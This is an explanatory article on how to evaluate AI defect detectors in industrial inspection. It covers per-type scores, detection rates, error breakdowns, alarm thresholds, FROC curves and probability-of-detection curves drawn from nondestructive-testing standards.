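Fine cracks in turbine blades are much harder to detect. *InspectVLM* (Wallace, Corley and Lwowski, 2025), from the drone-inspection company Zeitview, tested whether one vision-language model could replace several specialised models. The team trained Florence-2, a small vision-language model, on 292,341 images covering three inspection tasks and compared it with a conventional model for each task. On turbine cracks, Faster R-CNN, the conventional model, had a precision of 0.461 and a recall of 0.437, while the vision-language model had 0.165 and 0.198. Faster R-CNN therefore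 missed more than half of the cracks, and the vision-language model missed about four in five.

Some of InspectVLM's boxes covered more than 30% of the image and barely overlapped the crack. Others were in the wrong place or marked cracks that did not exist. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the model encodes positions too coarsely and lacks the multi-scale processing that conventional detectors use for small objects, but did not test either explanation.

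The same model did well at the simpler task of deciding whether an image of a turbine or a roof contained any anomaly, with a recall of 0.895 against 0.593 for a conventional classifier. That figure needs some caution, because from the fourth pass through the training data onwards the model answered "yes" to every image, which gives perfect recall but doesn't distinguish images with anomalies from those without. Florence-2 is much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so its failure on cracks may not carry over to them.

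### Is rarity to blame?

The NEU-DET results do not support the usual explanation for a low score, that the detector saw too few examples in training. Crazing is the third most common of the six types in the training images but scores worst, while pitted surface is the rarest and scores above 0.8. The rank correlation between Rajesh's training counts and YOLOv8l's AP is about −0.09, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Six types are too few for a firm estimate, but the aircraft results are similar. Paint peeling is one of the most frequent kinds of damage in the aircraft collection but scores below bird strikes, which are rare.

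In a larger set of types outside inspection, the number of training examples is modestly correlated with AP. *Smelly, dense, and spreaded* (2025) presents a collection of artworks with labels for objects related to smell, such as flowers and incense burners. The rank correlation is 0.38. Two types with fewer than 40 examples are among the best detected, while the second most common type, with more than 1,500, has below-average AP.

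*Error-Decomposed Class-Conditional Fusion for Statistically Guaranteed Hard-Category Robust Perception* (Luo, Shi and Xie, 2026) tests a detection system on 600 road images with eight types of damage. The system's mAP is 0.582, but its AP for one type, which the paper identifies only by the code "cz", is 0.089. The paper points out that the rarest type, "hbgdf", has far fewer training examples than cz but does not show the same concentration of errors.

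Their measure of concentration sorts a type's errors into four groups: the system produced no box near the defect, gave it the wrong label, gave a correct box too little confidence, or placed the box badly. It is then

concentration = (no box + wrong label) / (all four groups)

| Type | Training boxes | Error concentration |
|---|---|---|
| zxlf | 1,631 | 0.058 |
| hxlf | 1,330 | 0.036 |
| lmlj | 1,000 | 0.130 |
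| jl | 702 | 0.177 |
| kc | 492 | 0.133 |
| cz | 285 | 0.859 |
| ssf | 256 | 0.056 |
| hbgdf | 47 | 0.375 |

The result is the share of a defect type's errors that belong to the two most serious kinds, not an error rate. A type with 8 errors, 3 of them serious, gets 0.375, while a type with 1,000 errors, 36 of them serious, gets 0.036.

The figures do not show that the system detects hbgdf well. Its concentration is the second highest of the eight, and Luo and colleagues do not publish an AP for it. The seven types other than cz must average about 0.65 to produce the reported mAP, but hbgdf could score 0 if the other six averaged 0.76. If hbgdf is as rare in the test images as in the training images, the test images contain only about seven examples of it. The comparison between cz and ssf is more informative because they have almost the same number of training boxes but concentrations of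 0.859 and 0.056. Something besides scarcity makes the system fail outright on cz, though without an AP for ssf it is hard to say how much better the system does on that type.

Luo and colleagues also tried to improve the low AP for cz by using a separate rule for that class when merging boxes from different detectors. Its AP rose from 0.089 to 0.109, and the mAP rose by 0.003.

Earlier experiments on GC10-DET in 2024 tested the effect of rarity more directly. The researchers corrected the labels and added altered copies of images until every defect type was equally common among the images that showed a single type. They trained a small YOLOv5 model five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the data for testing. Rolled pit and crease scored above 0.93 in all five rounds, far better than in the YOLOv9 tests. *SteelDefectX* (2026), which merges GC10-DET, NEU-DET and two other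 steel collections, lists both types as rare. Inclusion, which is common in the merged collection, scored between 0.48 and 0.70, and silk spot between 0.56 and 0.69.

Altered copies of one image may have ended up on both sides of the split, which would inflate the scores of the types with the most copies. The same model did much worse on separate test images, where rolled pit fell to 0.574 and crease to 0.664. Many steel images show several defect types at once, but the model had trained only on images with one type. When the researchers trained on a more varied set that included mixed images, the mean AP on the test images rose from 0.659 to 0.881. Silk spot and inclusion were still the worst types, at 0.690 and 0.715.

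Rarity therefore seems to explain some low scores, such as those for rolled pits, but not others. Collecting more images of a low-scoring type may not solve the problem, and types with plenty of examples still need to be scored separately.

### Other reasons for low scores

Some defects have no clear edges. Crazing spreads over a large area, so two careful people could draw different boxes around it. If a detector marks a different part of the same crazing than the annotator did, the result counts as both a false positive and a miss. Ezeji and Rijal argue that boxes are unsuitable for such textures. They found a similar failure in MVTec AD, a collection of images of manufactured goods, where a YOLOv8 model had an AP of 0.049 for bent wires in a metal grid but averaged 0.953 on bottles.

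This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. After splitting the data, the researchers had only two to six MVTec AD examples of each defect type. They also did not check how often the detector found the crazing but drew the box in the wrong place, so their results don't distinguish misplaced boxes from missed defects. They recommend adding a second model that flags unusual texture without drawing boxes, but have not tested the combination.

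Other types are hard to tell apart. Crazing and rolled-in scale, the two lowest-scoring types in Ezeji and Rijal's test, share some visual features, according to *Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Algorithms for Surface Defect Detection*. A detector that confuses them scores lower on both. Chen et al. (2024), in *Unleashing the power of AI in detecting metal surface defects*, also warn that water spots and oil spots in GC10-DET have low contrast and are easy to mistake for other defects. Low contrast doesn't fully explain the GC10-DET scores, because both types score above 0.7 in the YOLOv9 results, while inclusion scores 0.314.

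Faintness better explains the scores for scratches on aircraft, which Huang and colleagues describe as subtle and variable, and for cracks on turbine blades, which Wallace and colleagues call barely visible. This is each team's interpretation of its results, and neither measured the effect of faintness.

Small size also matters for some defects. *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11* (2026) reports the best results for repair patches, which contrast strongly with the worn belt, and lower recall for small holes and punctures whose edges disappear under dust. But size does not explain the scores for crazing. Rajesh enlarged the NEU-DET images from 200 to 640 pixels across and found that every labelled box was larger than 32 by 32 pixels, the COCO limit for a small object. That limit equals about 10 by 10 pixels in the original photographs, so the finding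 rules out only the tiniest defects, but crazing usually covers a much larger area.

Finally, scores can differ because of the labels. *SteelDefectX* reports that steel collections use the same name for different defects, and that "inclusion" in one of them means a visually distinct slag defect. It treats the inclusions in NEU-DET and GC10-DET as comparable and merges them. Yet Liu and colleagues' method, trained separately on each collection, scored 0.876 on the NEU-DET inclusions and 0.314 on those in GC10-DET. The difference must come from the photographs, the way people drew the boxes or the mix of other defects, and not from inclusions being hard to detect in general. A manufacturer therefore can't look up how well detectors find a given defect and expect the same result on its own line.

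Wallace and colleagues say that, in their experience, many public inspection datasets have poor labels or contain only defects that are easy to see, which is another reason to expect worse results.

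## What counts as a miss when the detector is in use?

A low AP for a defect type does not always mean that those defects get past inspection. AP counts a crack as missed if the detector labels it "scratch" or draws its box a few pixels too low, but a person who checks every box would probably still find the crack. A high AP can also mislead, as with the ten low-confidence cracks that all fell below the alarm threshold.

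The detection rate measures what such a line lets through. It is the share of real defects of one type that draw an alarm, whatever label the detector gives them:

detection rate for cracks = cracks with an alarm on them / all cracks in the test images

A detection rate means little without the alarm threshold that produced it.

### Reading the detection rate from a confusion matrix

In the Ultralytics confusion matrix, each column is a true defect type and each row is a predicted label, with an extra "background" column and row. The software first discards every box with a confidence of 0.25 or lower, the default threshold. It then takes the remaining boxes in order of confidence and matches each, regardless of label, to the unmatched defect it overlaps most, if their IoU is above 0.5. Unmatched defects go in the background row, and unmatched boxes go in the background column.

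Suppose a test set has 100 defects of each of three types, and the matrix looks like this:

| Predicted label | True crack | True scratch | True corrosion | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 40 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Scratch | 50 | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| Corrosion | 0 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Background | 10 | 7 | 54 | |

Each crack appears once in the crack column, so the detection rate is the share of cracks above the bottom row, here 90 out of 100. In the normalised version of the plot, which divides each column by its total, the detection rate is 1 minus the crack column's bottom cell. That version doesn't show the number of false calls, because it also divides the background column by its total.

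The detector labels only 40 of the 100 cracks correctly. If it never labels the other 60 as cracks, even at low confidence, crack AP cannot exceed 0.40, although it raises an alarm for 90 of the 100.

Corrosion can show the reverse. Suppose the detector also draws a correct box on 50 of the 54 missed patches, with confidences between 0.11 and 0.24, and gives no false corrosion box a confidence above 0.10. Corrosion AP is then 0.96, but the detection rate is still 46%. A team that set priorities by AP would work on cracks while the detector missed more than half of the corrosion patches. Lowering the corrosion threshold to 0.10 would raise the detection rate to 96% without adding any false calls.

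If a crack has a "scratch" box with confidence 0.6 and a "crack" box with confidence 0.5, the matrix matches the crack to the "scratch" box and counts the "crack" box as a false positive, whereas AP would give credit for the "crack" box. A loose box on a crack appears twice, as a missed crack in the bottom row and as a false positive in the last column. The detection rate is therefore better measured by rerunning the matching with a lower IoU limit, which the function accepts as a setting.

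### How close does a box have to be?

Medical imaging has dealt with this question for decades. The online textbook chapter *The FROC paradigm* describes a late-1970s experiment that closely resembles an inspection task. Bunch and colleagues drilled 10 to 20 small holes in each of ten Teflon sheets, X-rayed the sheets and asked observers to mark every hole they saw. A mark counted if it was within about 1 mm of a hole. The chapter advises against a rigid rule for how close a mark must be, and treats this as a practical decision that depends on what happens next.

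Recent papers use different rules to decide whether a detection counts. *T-SYNTH* (2025), a set of synthetic breast images, counts a box as correct if its centre is within 100 pixels of the true centre, or within half the true box's diagonal of it. *Sequential PatchCore* (2025), on surface inspection, measures how much of a defect the prediction covers, and recall for each defect class changes with how much coverage is required.

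A very loose rule counts lucky overlaps as detections. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested three anomaly detectors, which learn what normal surfaces look like and mark anything that looks different. On 120 images of tiny defects, tested repeatedly, the detectors raised 378 alarms, of which 230 overlapped the defect. Deng then compared the same alarms with the defect positions from other images. For one detector and camera setting, 68.7% of alarms overlapped a defect with the right positions and 68.0% with the wrong ones. The detector was marking places where defects often occur. Only one of the nine combinations of detector and camera setting was clearly better than chance.

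These defects were very small and the detectors marked positions on a coarse grid, so box detectors may do better. The check is easy to repeat by matching each image's boxes to another image's labels and seeing how far the detection rate falls.

### When the label decides what happens

The detection rate is a sufficient measure only if every alarm leads to the same response. On American railways, a defect's name helps determine the legally required action, so a wrong label on a detected defect can lead to the wrong repair or the wrong urgency.

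On an automated line, a wrong label can let a bad part through. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a Bosch system that inspects fuel injector needles. A detector marks defects on the needle's seat under eight labels, and ten rules taken from the company's quality standards then determine which marks count. Near the tip, the rules ignore every mark that isn't labelled "tip damage". Lower down, away from the critical sealing line, they allow grinding marks up to 40 by 30 pixels and other marks up to 28 by 28. Real tip damage that the detector labelled "droplet" would therefore pass, just as if the detector had missed it.

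Even so, the rules are useful. Without them, the system rejected 159 of 276 good needles. The rules that use label, region and size cut this to 40 on their own, and all ten together cut it to 30. The system still rejected all 104 bad needles in the test.

On a line like this, the detection rate should count only boxes whose labels lead to action. If the line in the matrix example ignored scratches, its detection rate for cracks would be 40%, because the 50 cracks labelled "scratch" would not trigger an alarm.

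### Six kinds of error

A team can investigate why a defect type scores badly by sorting its errors with TIDE, a free tool from Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020). TIDE uses two IoU thresholds, 0.5 for a good match and 0.1 for any real overlap.

| Error | How TIDE defines it | What it means for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with a defect of another type | The alarm is in the right place under the wrong name |
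| Localisation | Right label, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Someone looks, but the box gives the wrong size |
| Both | Wrong label, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Someone looks close by, for the wrong thing |
| Duplicate | A further box on a defect already found | A little extra checking |
| Background | IoU below 0.1 with every defect | A false call, or a defect missing from the labels |
| Missed | A defect with no match and no classification or localisation error | Probably nobody looks |

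A defect whose only box is both loose and wrongly labelled also counts as missed, so the last row somewhat overstates how many defects the line would let through.

TIDE measures the effect of each kind of error by correcting that kind alone and recording how much AP rises. Bolya and colleagues applied this to Mask R-CNN, a common detector, on COCO photographs. At an IoU cut-off of 0.5, correcting localisation errors added 6.2 points and correcting missed objects added 7.0. At 0.9, the gains were 55.1 and 4.9 points. Loose boxes therefore account for much of what mAP50-95 penalises. For inspection, counting the six kinds of error for each defect type at the alarm threshold is more useful than relying on their effect on AP.

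Breaking errors down by type can keep a team from fixing the wrong problem. In *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, Adeniji, Obasi and colleagues (2026) suspected that detectors were mistaking white blood cells for malaria parasites, so they trained a YOLOv12 model with labels for both. About 95% of its false positives were background errors and none were classification errors, so they attributed the false positives to stain debris and uneven slide preparation. A factory team might similarly add labels for harmless scratches when dust is causing the false calls.

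When Bolya and colleagues examined the 100 most confident background errors on COCO, bad labels explained 50 of them, so someone should check the labels for the most confident "false calls" before blaming the detector. An error's name also doesn't identify which part of the model is at fault. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traced most localisation errors in two detectors to the part that assigns labels and confidence, rather than the part that places boxes, so tighter boxes in the training data might not help with those errors.

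### One alarm per image

Some lines need only a yes or no for each image or part, because any alarm sends the whole item for review. In *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge*, Hossen, Mistry and Kamal (2026) report that their YOLOv5n model had a box recall of 0.637 on knitted fabric, so it missed more than a third of the defects. Scored per image, however, it classified 199 of 202 images correctly as defective or clean (98.5%) and missed only one of the 172 defective images.

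The two results are compatible because the fabric images have nearly five labelled defects each on average. If a detector finds each defect with a probability of 0.637, independently of the others, the chance that it finds at least one of five is

1 − (1 − 0.637)⁵ ≈ 0.994

which is what the study observed: 171 of 172. For an image with a single defect, the chance is still only 0.637. Image-level accuracy therefore says little about a lone hole in otherwise sound cloth.

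Scoring by image also hides which defect types the detector misses. Oil spots make up 65.7% of the labelled defects in the fabric collection and holes 14.0%. If the detector finds only the oil spot in an image that contains both, the image counts as correct. Hossen and colleagues report no results by type and warn that oil spots may dominate their mAP as well. An inspector who cares about holes needs to know in how many of the images with a hole the detector flagged the hole itself.

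Box scores can't replace image scores either. YOLOv8n had a box recall of 0.604 in the same study, close to YOLOv5n's, but it missed 20 defective images while YOLOv5n missed one. *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar mismatch between the two kinds of score in a circuit-board competition that scores localisation and whole-image screening separately. A longer-trained model did slightly better on localisation than a shorter-trained one, 0.826 against 0.819, but worse on screening, 0.543 against 0.629. The paper concludes that picking a model by mAP can work against reliable screening.

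Image-level and part-level scores can also count a bad part as caught when the detector flagged only a harmless mark. The seat detector at Bosch found and correctly labelled only 37.2% of the defects in single test images, and the system compensated by photographing each needle from 18 angles. But before the rules were added, the system rejected 57.6% of good needles, so a bad needle whose real defect it had missed would have had a similar chance of being rejected for a harmless mark. The result with the rules is much more convincing, since the system still caught all 104 bad needles while rejecting only 10.9% of good ones. Krishnaraj and Chopade give one recall for all the bad needles, which could still hide a weakness on a rare defect type.

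### Setting an alarm threshold for each type

Detectors spread their confidence scores differently from one type to the next, so one threshold rarely suits them all. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) found that the best threshold varied considerably between classes and between detectors, and that separate thresholds for each class improved a video detector. Oksuz and colleagues later came to the same conclusion. Their "best" threshold balances misses, false positives and loose boxes, however, and a safety inspection has to start from the misses. For each type, a team can proceed as follows:

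1. Fix the required detection rate. This depends on what a miss costs compared with a false call.
2. For each real defect of the type, record the highest confidence of any box on it. Sort these values and set the threshold just low enough to include the required share.
3. Count the false calls at that threshold and divide by the number of images.
4. Multiply by the number of images per shift and the time that each check takes.

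Suppose a team has 2,000 images containing 50 cracks, the line takes 10,000 images per shift, and a reviewer needs 10 seconds to dismiss a false call.

| Threshold | Cracks with an alarm | Detection rate | False calls | False calls per image | Checking time per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 35 | 70% | 40 | 0.02 | 0.6 hours |
| 0.25 | 43 | 86% | 160 | 0.08 | 2.2 hours |
| 0.10 | 48 | 96% | 600 | 0.30 | 8.3 hours |
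| 0.05 | 49 | 98% | 1,800 | 0.90 | 25 hours |

If the plant requires the detector to catch 95% of cracks, it needs a threshold of 0.10 and one inspector working full time on false crack calls. It can pay for that, improve the images or the detector, or openly accept a lower rate. Leaving the threshold at the software's default of 0.25 would let 14% of cracks through without anyone having decided that this was acceptable. The circuit-board team tried a range of settings and chose 0.08.

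A threshold applies to the label the detector predicts, which may not be the defect's true type. In the matrix example, the detector labels 50 of the 100 cracks as scratches. Lowering the crack threshold might not recover any missed cracks, and raising the scratch threshold to remove the 30 false scratch calls could lose many of those 50 cracks. Teams therefore have to recheck the detection rate of every type after changing any threshold.

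### False calls per image and the FROC curve

A free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve plots the detection rate in the table against false calls per image, with one point for each threshold. The horizontal axis can run past 1 because an image can have several false calls. A defect counts as found when a mark is close enough to it, so the curve also depends on the matching rule.

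Precision, the other common measure of false calls, does not account for the number of clean images. If the team added 18,000 clean images and the detector raised no alarms on them, precision and AP would not change, but false calls per image would fall to a tenth of their previous value. *T-SYNTH* notes that medical screening often uses FROC instead because most exams contain no true findings and false positives per image show the workload more directly. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, describes the choice between AP and FROC as one between standardised technical validation and interpretable validation for an application. Its example also shows that a single summary score for the FROC curve depends on the chosen range of false positives per image. Reporting the detection rate at an acceptable number of false calls avoids that problem.

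A test set needs enough defect-free images, in realistic variety. PICCOLO, a public colonoscopy test set, has only one image without a polyp among its 333. *TRUE-Colon* (Doerrich, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures false alarms on full-length recordings instead, in which more than 85% of frames show no polyp. At a fixed threshold of 0.2, a YOLOv8 model raised an alarm on 2.0% of the polyp-free frames and RT-DETR on 8.2%. RT-DETR also found the polyp in 72.0% of the frames that had one, against 50.8% for YOLOv8. When each detector's threshold was set to give false alarms on about 4% of polyp-free frames, RT-DETR found the polyp in 65.1% of frames that had one and YOLOv8 in 60.5%, so most of RT-DETR's lead at 0.2 came from raising alarms more often.

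When defects are rare, false calls can make up most of the work. The fabric system has a cheap first stage that passes suspicious images on to the YOLO model. Hossen and colleagues calculate the share that it passes on as

share passed on = defective share × recall + clean share × false-alarm rate

In the test, 8.0% of images were defective. The first stage flagged all of these and 49.3% of the clean ones, so it sent 53.4% of all images to the second stage, and 85% of those were false alarms. If only 1% of images were defective, it would still send on about half. When the second stage is a person, the same calculation gives the share of images they have to review.

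A very cautious threshold can leave reviewers with most images to check. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system that classifies surface defects, sends an image to a person if the system's confidence is below 0.90, which happened for 237 of 270 test images.

### Why the threshold needs its own data

If a team chooses a threshold on the same images it reports on, the detection rate will look better than it is. Hossen and colleagues set the threshold of their first stage so that it would flag all 20 defective images in the test set, then reported 20 out of 20, which they say is not an independent estimate. Even if new defects are just like the old ones, the next one has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring lower than all 20, so a threshold set just below the lowest score would miss about 5% on average. *TRUE-Colon* also chose its matched thresholds on the test recordings, and Doerrich and colleagues warn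 that this is suitable for comparing detectors but not for setting up a working system.

The remedy is to divide the data into three sets: training images, images for choosing thresholds, and test images that nobody uses until the thresholds are final. Krishnaraj and Chopade fixed their confidence thresholds and rules before testing on 380 needles that they had not used to develop the models.

Deng set thresholds on 150 normal images per run, aiming for false alarms on at most 10% of normal images. On separate normal images, the average false-alarm rates were between 4.8% and 6.8%. For a stricter limit of 1%, a team needs at least 299 normal images to claim with 95% confidence that the limit will be met, without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. That claim holds only while the line keeps producing the same kind of normal image.

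A detector whose false alarms are controlled can still miss many defects. One of Deng's detectors had an average AUROC of 0.974, where 1 means that every defective image scores above every normal one. At the chosen thresholds, it flagged an average of 70.7% of the tiny defects. Across three random splits of the normal images, the AUROC varied by only about 0.006, but the share of tiny defects flagged ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, so a team that tried only one split could have reported either extreme.

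## How does detection depend on a defect's size and severity?

Like AP, the detection rate counts every crack equally, whatever its size. Suppose a team tests detectors C and D on the same 100 cracks, 20 of each length, with the alarm thresholds already fixed:

| Crack length | Found by C | Found by D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 3 | 12 |
| 1 mm | 10 | 13 |
| 2 mm | 18 | 14 |
| 3 mm | 19 | 15 |
| 5 mm | 20 | 16 |
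| All | 70 | 70 |

Detectors C and D both find 70% of the cracks. C finds every crack longer than 3 mm, but D misses four of the 5 mm cracks. If a 5 mm crack can break the part, D is more dangerous, even though it finds four times as many of the shortest cracks as C does.

The rate also depends on which cracks are in the test. C finds 33% of the cracks if the test includes only the two shortest lengths, and 98% if it includes only the two longest. Bismut and Straub (2021), in *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, warn that a single detection rate for "flaw or no flaw" holds only for the mix of sizes it was measured on. Published recalls for cracks are therefore hard to compare unless the papers also give the crack sizes.

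### Plotting detection against size

Inspectors who look for flaws with ultrasound, X-rays or fluorescent dye faced this problem long before neural networks. The standard tool in their field, nondestructive testing, is the probability-of-detection (POD) curve, which plots the chance of finding a flaw against its size. Bismut and Straub trace the statistics to biological experiments of the 1950s that related the dose of a substance to the response it produced. In inspection, crack size replaces the dose and detection replaces the response.

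The usual model for hit-or-miss results is

ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = b0 + b1 ln a

where a is the flaw size. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of detection. The two coefficients come from test data: b1 sets how steeply the curve rises, and b0 then sets where along the size axis it does so. With b0 = 0, b1 = 3 and size in millimetres, the formula simplifies to POD = a³ / (1 + a³), which gives these values:

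| Crack size | 0.5 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm | 3 mm | 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD | 11% | 50% | 89% | 96% | 99% |

A defect of size a90 has a 90% chance of detection, which is odds of nine to one. Here a³ = 9, so a90 is about 2.1 mm. For other coefficients, a90 = exp((ln 9 − b0) / b1).

Each POD curve applies to one alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the whole curve but also produces more false calls, which the curve doesn't show because its formula gives a POD of zero at size zero. A POD curve, like a detection rate, is therefore incomplete without a false-call rate.

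### From a90 to a90/95

A fitted a90 is only an estimate, and about half the time it will be smaller than the true value. Engineers therefore use a90/95, the size for which a test has shown a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence. Two documents describe how to estimate it. One is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook better known as MIL-HDBK-1823A. The other is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), or E2862, from an international standards body. The procedure runs as follows:

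1. The team inspects specimens that contain flaws of known size and records a hit or a miss for each flaw.
2. Software finds the values of b0 and b1 that make the observed hits and misses most probable. This is the maximum-likelihood fit, and it gives a90.
3. The software then looks at other pairs of b0 and b1 that fit nearly as well, and takes the lowest POD that any of them gives at each size.
4. The size at which this lower curve reaches 90% is a90/95.

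The 95% in a90/95 means that if the team repeated the experiment many times under the same conditions, a90/95 would be larger than the true a90 in 95% of the repeats. The gap between the two shrinks as the test includes more flaws. For the example curve, which has a true a90 of 2.1 mm, a rough calculation gives an a90/95 of about 2.8 mm from 60 cracks spread evenly between 0.3 and 3.2 mm, and about 2.6 mm from 120 cracks.

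A curve can't be fitted if a detector finds every flaw, or finds every flaw above some size and none below it, because no single pair of coefficients fits best and the fitting software doesn't converge. ASTM forbids using a curve in these cases, and considers the specimens inadequate for the test if the detector found every flaw. It also tells analysts to compare the fitted curve with the plain detection rates in size bands. If a result looks odd, such as a missed large flaw, it tells them to rerun the fit without that result and report both versions.

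The choice of 90 and 95 has no deep justification. Bismut and Straub cite a 1979 source that attributes the Air Force's target to a desired degree of caution and to what test programmes could manage. NASA uses the same target. In *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (2023), Parker, Koshti and colleagues searched fifty years of records and found no rationale for it.

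After every clean inspection, engineers assume that a crack of the a90/95 size remains in the worst place, and calculate how long it would take to grow until the part fails. According to *Flaw Detection Reliability Criteria* (Berens and Hovey, 1984), a report for the US Air Force, the service then scheduled the next inspection at half that time. A detection rate of 70% for "cracks" would be useless here because the calculation needs a crack length.

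### What the specimens must be like

The Department of Defense says that the purpose of a probability of detection (POD) test is to find the largest crack a system can miss, rather than the smallest it can detect. Its handbook calls for at least 60 flawed sites when each result is only a hit or a miss, and says that 120 give a noticeably more precise answer. It also calls for at least three times as many unflawed sites as flawed ones, to measure false calls and keep inspectors from guessing.

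The sizes of the test flaws need as much thought as their number. Cracks that every inspector finds, or that none finds, add little information. NASA's guidance, as Parker and colleagues describe it, recommends that about half the flaws fall in the size range where hits and misses overlap, and that inspectors miss 30 to 50% of all the flaws. A public dataset made up mostly of obvious defects doesn't meet this recommendation, however large it is.

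The specimens should match the real parts in shape, material and surface finish, and fatigue cracks should grow in them much as they do in service. Notches cut by electrical discharge can confirm that a scan covers the right area, but according to the handbook they are insufficient for measuring the response to real cracks. When an inspection produces images, the test should cover the variables that affect them, such as brightness, contrast and ambient lighting. Each flaw must also be measured independently of the inspection, which NASA's original study did by breaking the specimens open afterwards.

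Two further rules matter especially for learned detectors. The inspector must not already know the specimens, so a team should keep every image of them out of the training data. Repeated inspections of the same flaw also count as only one flaw, so sixty photographs of one crack from different angles are a sample of one.

### How well do people do?

A detector's a90/95 is hard to judge without a human baseline. The best-documented baseline is a 1973 study for the Space Shuttle, which Parker and colleagues reanalysed with modern methods. Five to seven inspectors per method examined 420 fatigue cracks in 164 aluminium specimens.

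With X-rays, the seven inspectors' a90/95 values ranged from 59% to 79% of the metal's thickness, so even the best inspector could reliably detect only cracks that went more than halfway through. The 1973 analysis gave a lower range, 53% to 66%, because it grouped cracks of very different sizes as if they were equally easy to find. NASA also wants to know what size of crack nearly all inspectors can find reliably. The original estimate of that size for X-rays was 70% of the thickness, and the reanalysis raised it to 83%.

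Even the corrected figures may overstate how well the inspectors did. Technicians had etched the specimens with chemicals, which made many cracks visible to the naked eye, and X-ray inspection does not normally involve etching. The study had no unflawed specimens, so the inspectors' false-call rate is unknown.

The same inspector can also do better or worse depending on the part. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026), one inspector's results on weld images changed from misses to hits over flaw sizes from 15 to 40 microns. The paper attributes this spread largely to variation in weld thickness.

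### Curves for learned detectors

Some researchers have fitted probability-of-detection (POD) curves to neural networks' results. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues, 2019) compared a network with three experienced inspectors on 200 ultrasonic images of a stainless-steel pipe weld, 86 of which contained cracks. The network decided only whether an image contained a crack and did not draw boxes around cracks.

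| | Detectable crack size | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | 3.0 mm | 36 |
| Inspector 2 | 2.7 mm | 917 |
| Inspector 3 | 5.6 mm | 2 |
| Network | 0.9 mm | 0 |

Inspector 2 had the smallest detectable crack size of the three people but made more than four false calls per image, while inspector 3 made almost none but needed cracks to be twice as large. Ranking them by crack size alone would favor inspector 2, whose false calls make them the wrong choice for a production line.

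The network's 0.9 mm, which looks far better than any of these, is the size of the smallest crack it found. It is not a fitted value, because the network found all 86 cracks and no curve would fit. To make the software converge, the researchers added 30 invented misses of cracks of size zero to everyone's results, which slightly improved the inspectors' figures. ASTM's practice allows only results from real flaws in the fit. The paper also labels the sizes inconsistently, as a90/50 (the same as a90) in some places and a90/95 in others.

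A more serious limitation is that all the test images came from three physical cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. The researchers simulated other cracks by scaling down the recorded signals and moving them elsewhere in the scan, and they built the training images from the same three cracks. The results are evidence that the network recognises weakened copies of those cracks better than people do. Virkkunen and colleagues say that three cracks are clearly too few to represent natural variation, and they do not expect the network to work as it is on cracks in general.

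In *Quantifying the effect of X-ray scattering for data generation*, Andriiashen, van Liere and colleagues (2023) used simulated flaws, with 1,000 test objects for each combination of material and X-ray voltage. Their networks were tested on finding a cavity inside a cylinder of plastic, aluminium or iron. A cavity counted as found if the network's outline matched it with a pixel-level F1 above 50%. The average score did little to distinguish the networks. On iron at 450 kilovolts, one scored 43% and another 44%, each with a standard deviation of 40 points. The probability-of-detection (POD) curves were much more precise. For networks trained on realistic simulated images, a90 was between 1.17 and 1.59 mm, depending on material and voltage, and a90/95 was at most 0.09 mm larger.

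However, those curves average over easy and hard positions. X-rays that scatter inside the object blur the image, so the researchers added the amount of scattering at the cavity to the model as a second variable. For iron at 300 kilovolts, the overall a90 was 1.59 mm, but it ranged from 1.02 mm with no scattering to 5.84 mm at the highest level in the test. The 5.84 mm figure is an extrapolation, since the largest cavities were only about 2.6 mm across, but it suggests that the networks would miss most of the cavities in the worst positions.

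Camera-based work is newer. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) applies the method to bridges, where POD curves are already the standard way to evaluate inspection methods, including inspection by eye. The paper also describes how to convert a continuous detection signal into hits and misses by counting a crack as found if the signal exceeds a chosen threshold. A box detector's confidence score can serve as that signal, so a team can fit a curve at its own alarm threshold.

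The slope of a fitted curve matters as much as its a90. If the example curve had b1 = 1 instead of 3 and the same a90 of 2.1 mm, the detector would miss about 4% of 5 mm cracks instead of 0.8%.

### Where a size curve misleads

Box detectors measure defects in pixels, but engineers need a POD curve in millimetres. A 20 mm crack might span 200 pixels in a close photograph and 40 in one taken from a drone. Plotting detection against pixels shows how large a crack must appear in the image, which helps a team decide how close the camera should be but does not give a flaw size for a strength calculation. Deng modelled detection using each defect's area in pixels and its contrast with the surroundings, and declines to interpret the result as a minimum detectable area. A team that knows the scale of its photographs can fit the curve to physical length and add pixels per millimetre as a second variable,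 which ASTM's practice permits.

A defect's contrast in the image may affect detection more than its size does. *X-ray Image Generation as a Method of Performance Prediction for Real-Time Inspection* (2024) fits probability of detection (POD) for foreign objects against their contrast, which depends on their thickness and their position within the product. Contrast probably matters in photographs too, where a long, tightly closed crack can be fainter than a short open one. A contrast curve explains why a detector misses defects, but an engineer still needs to know which defect lengths have low contrast.

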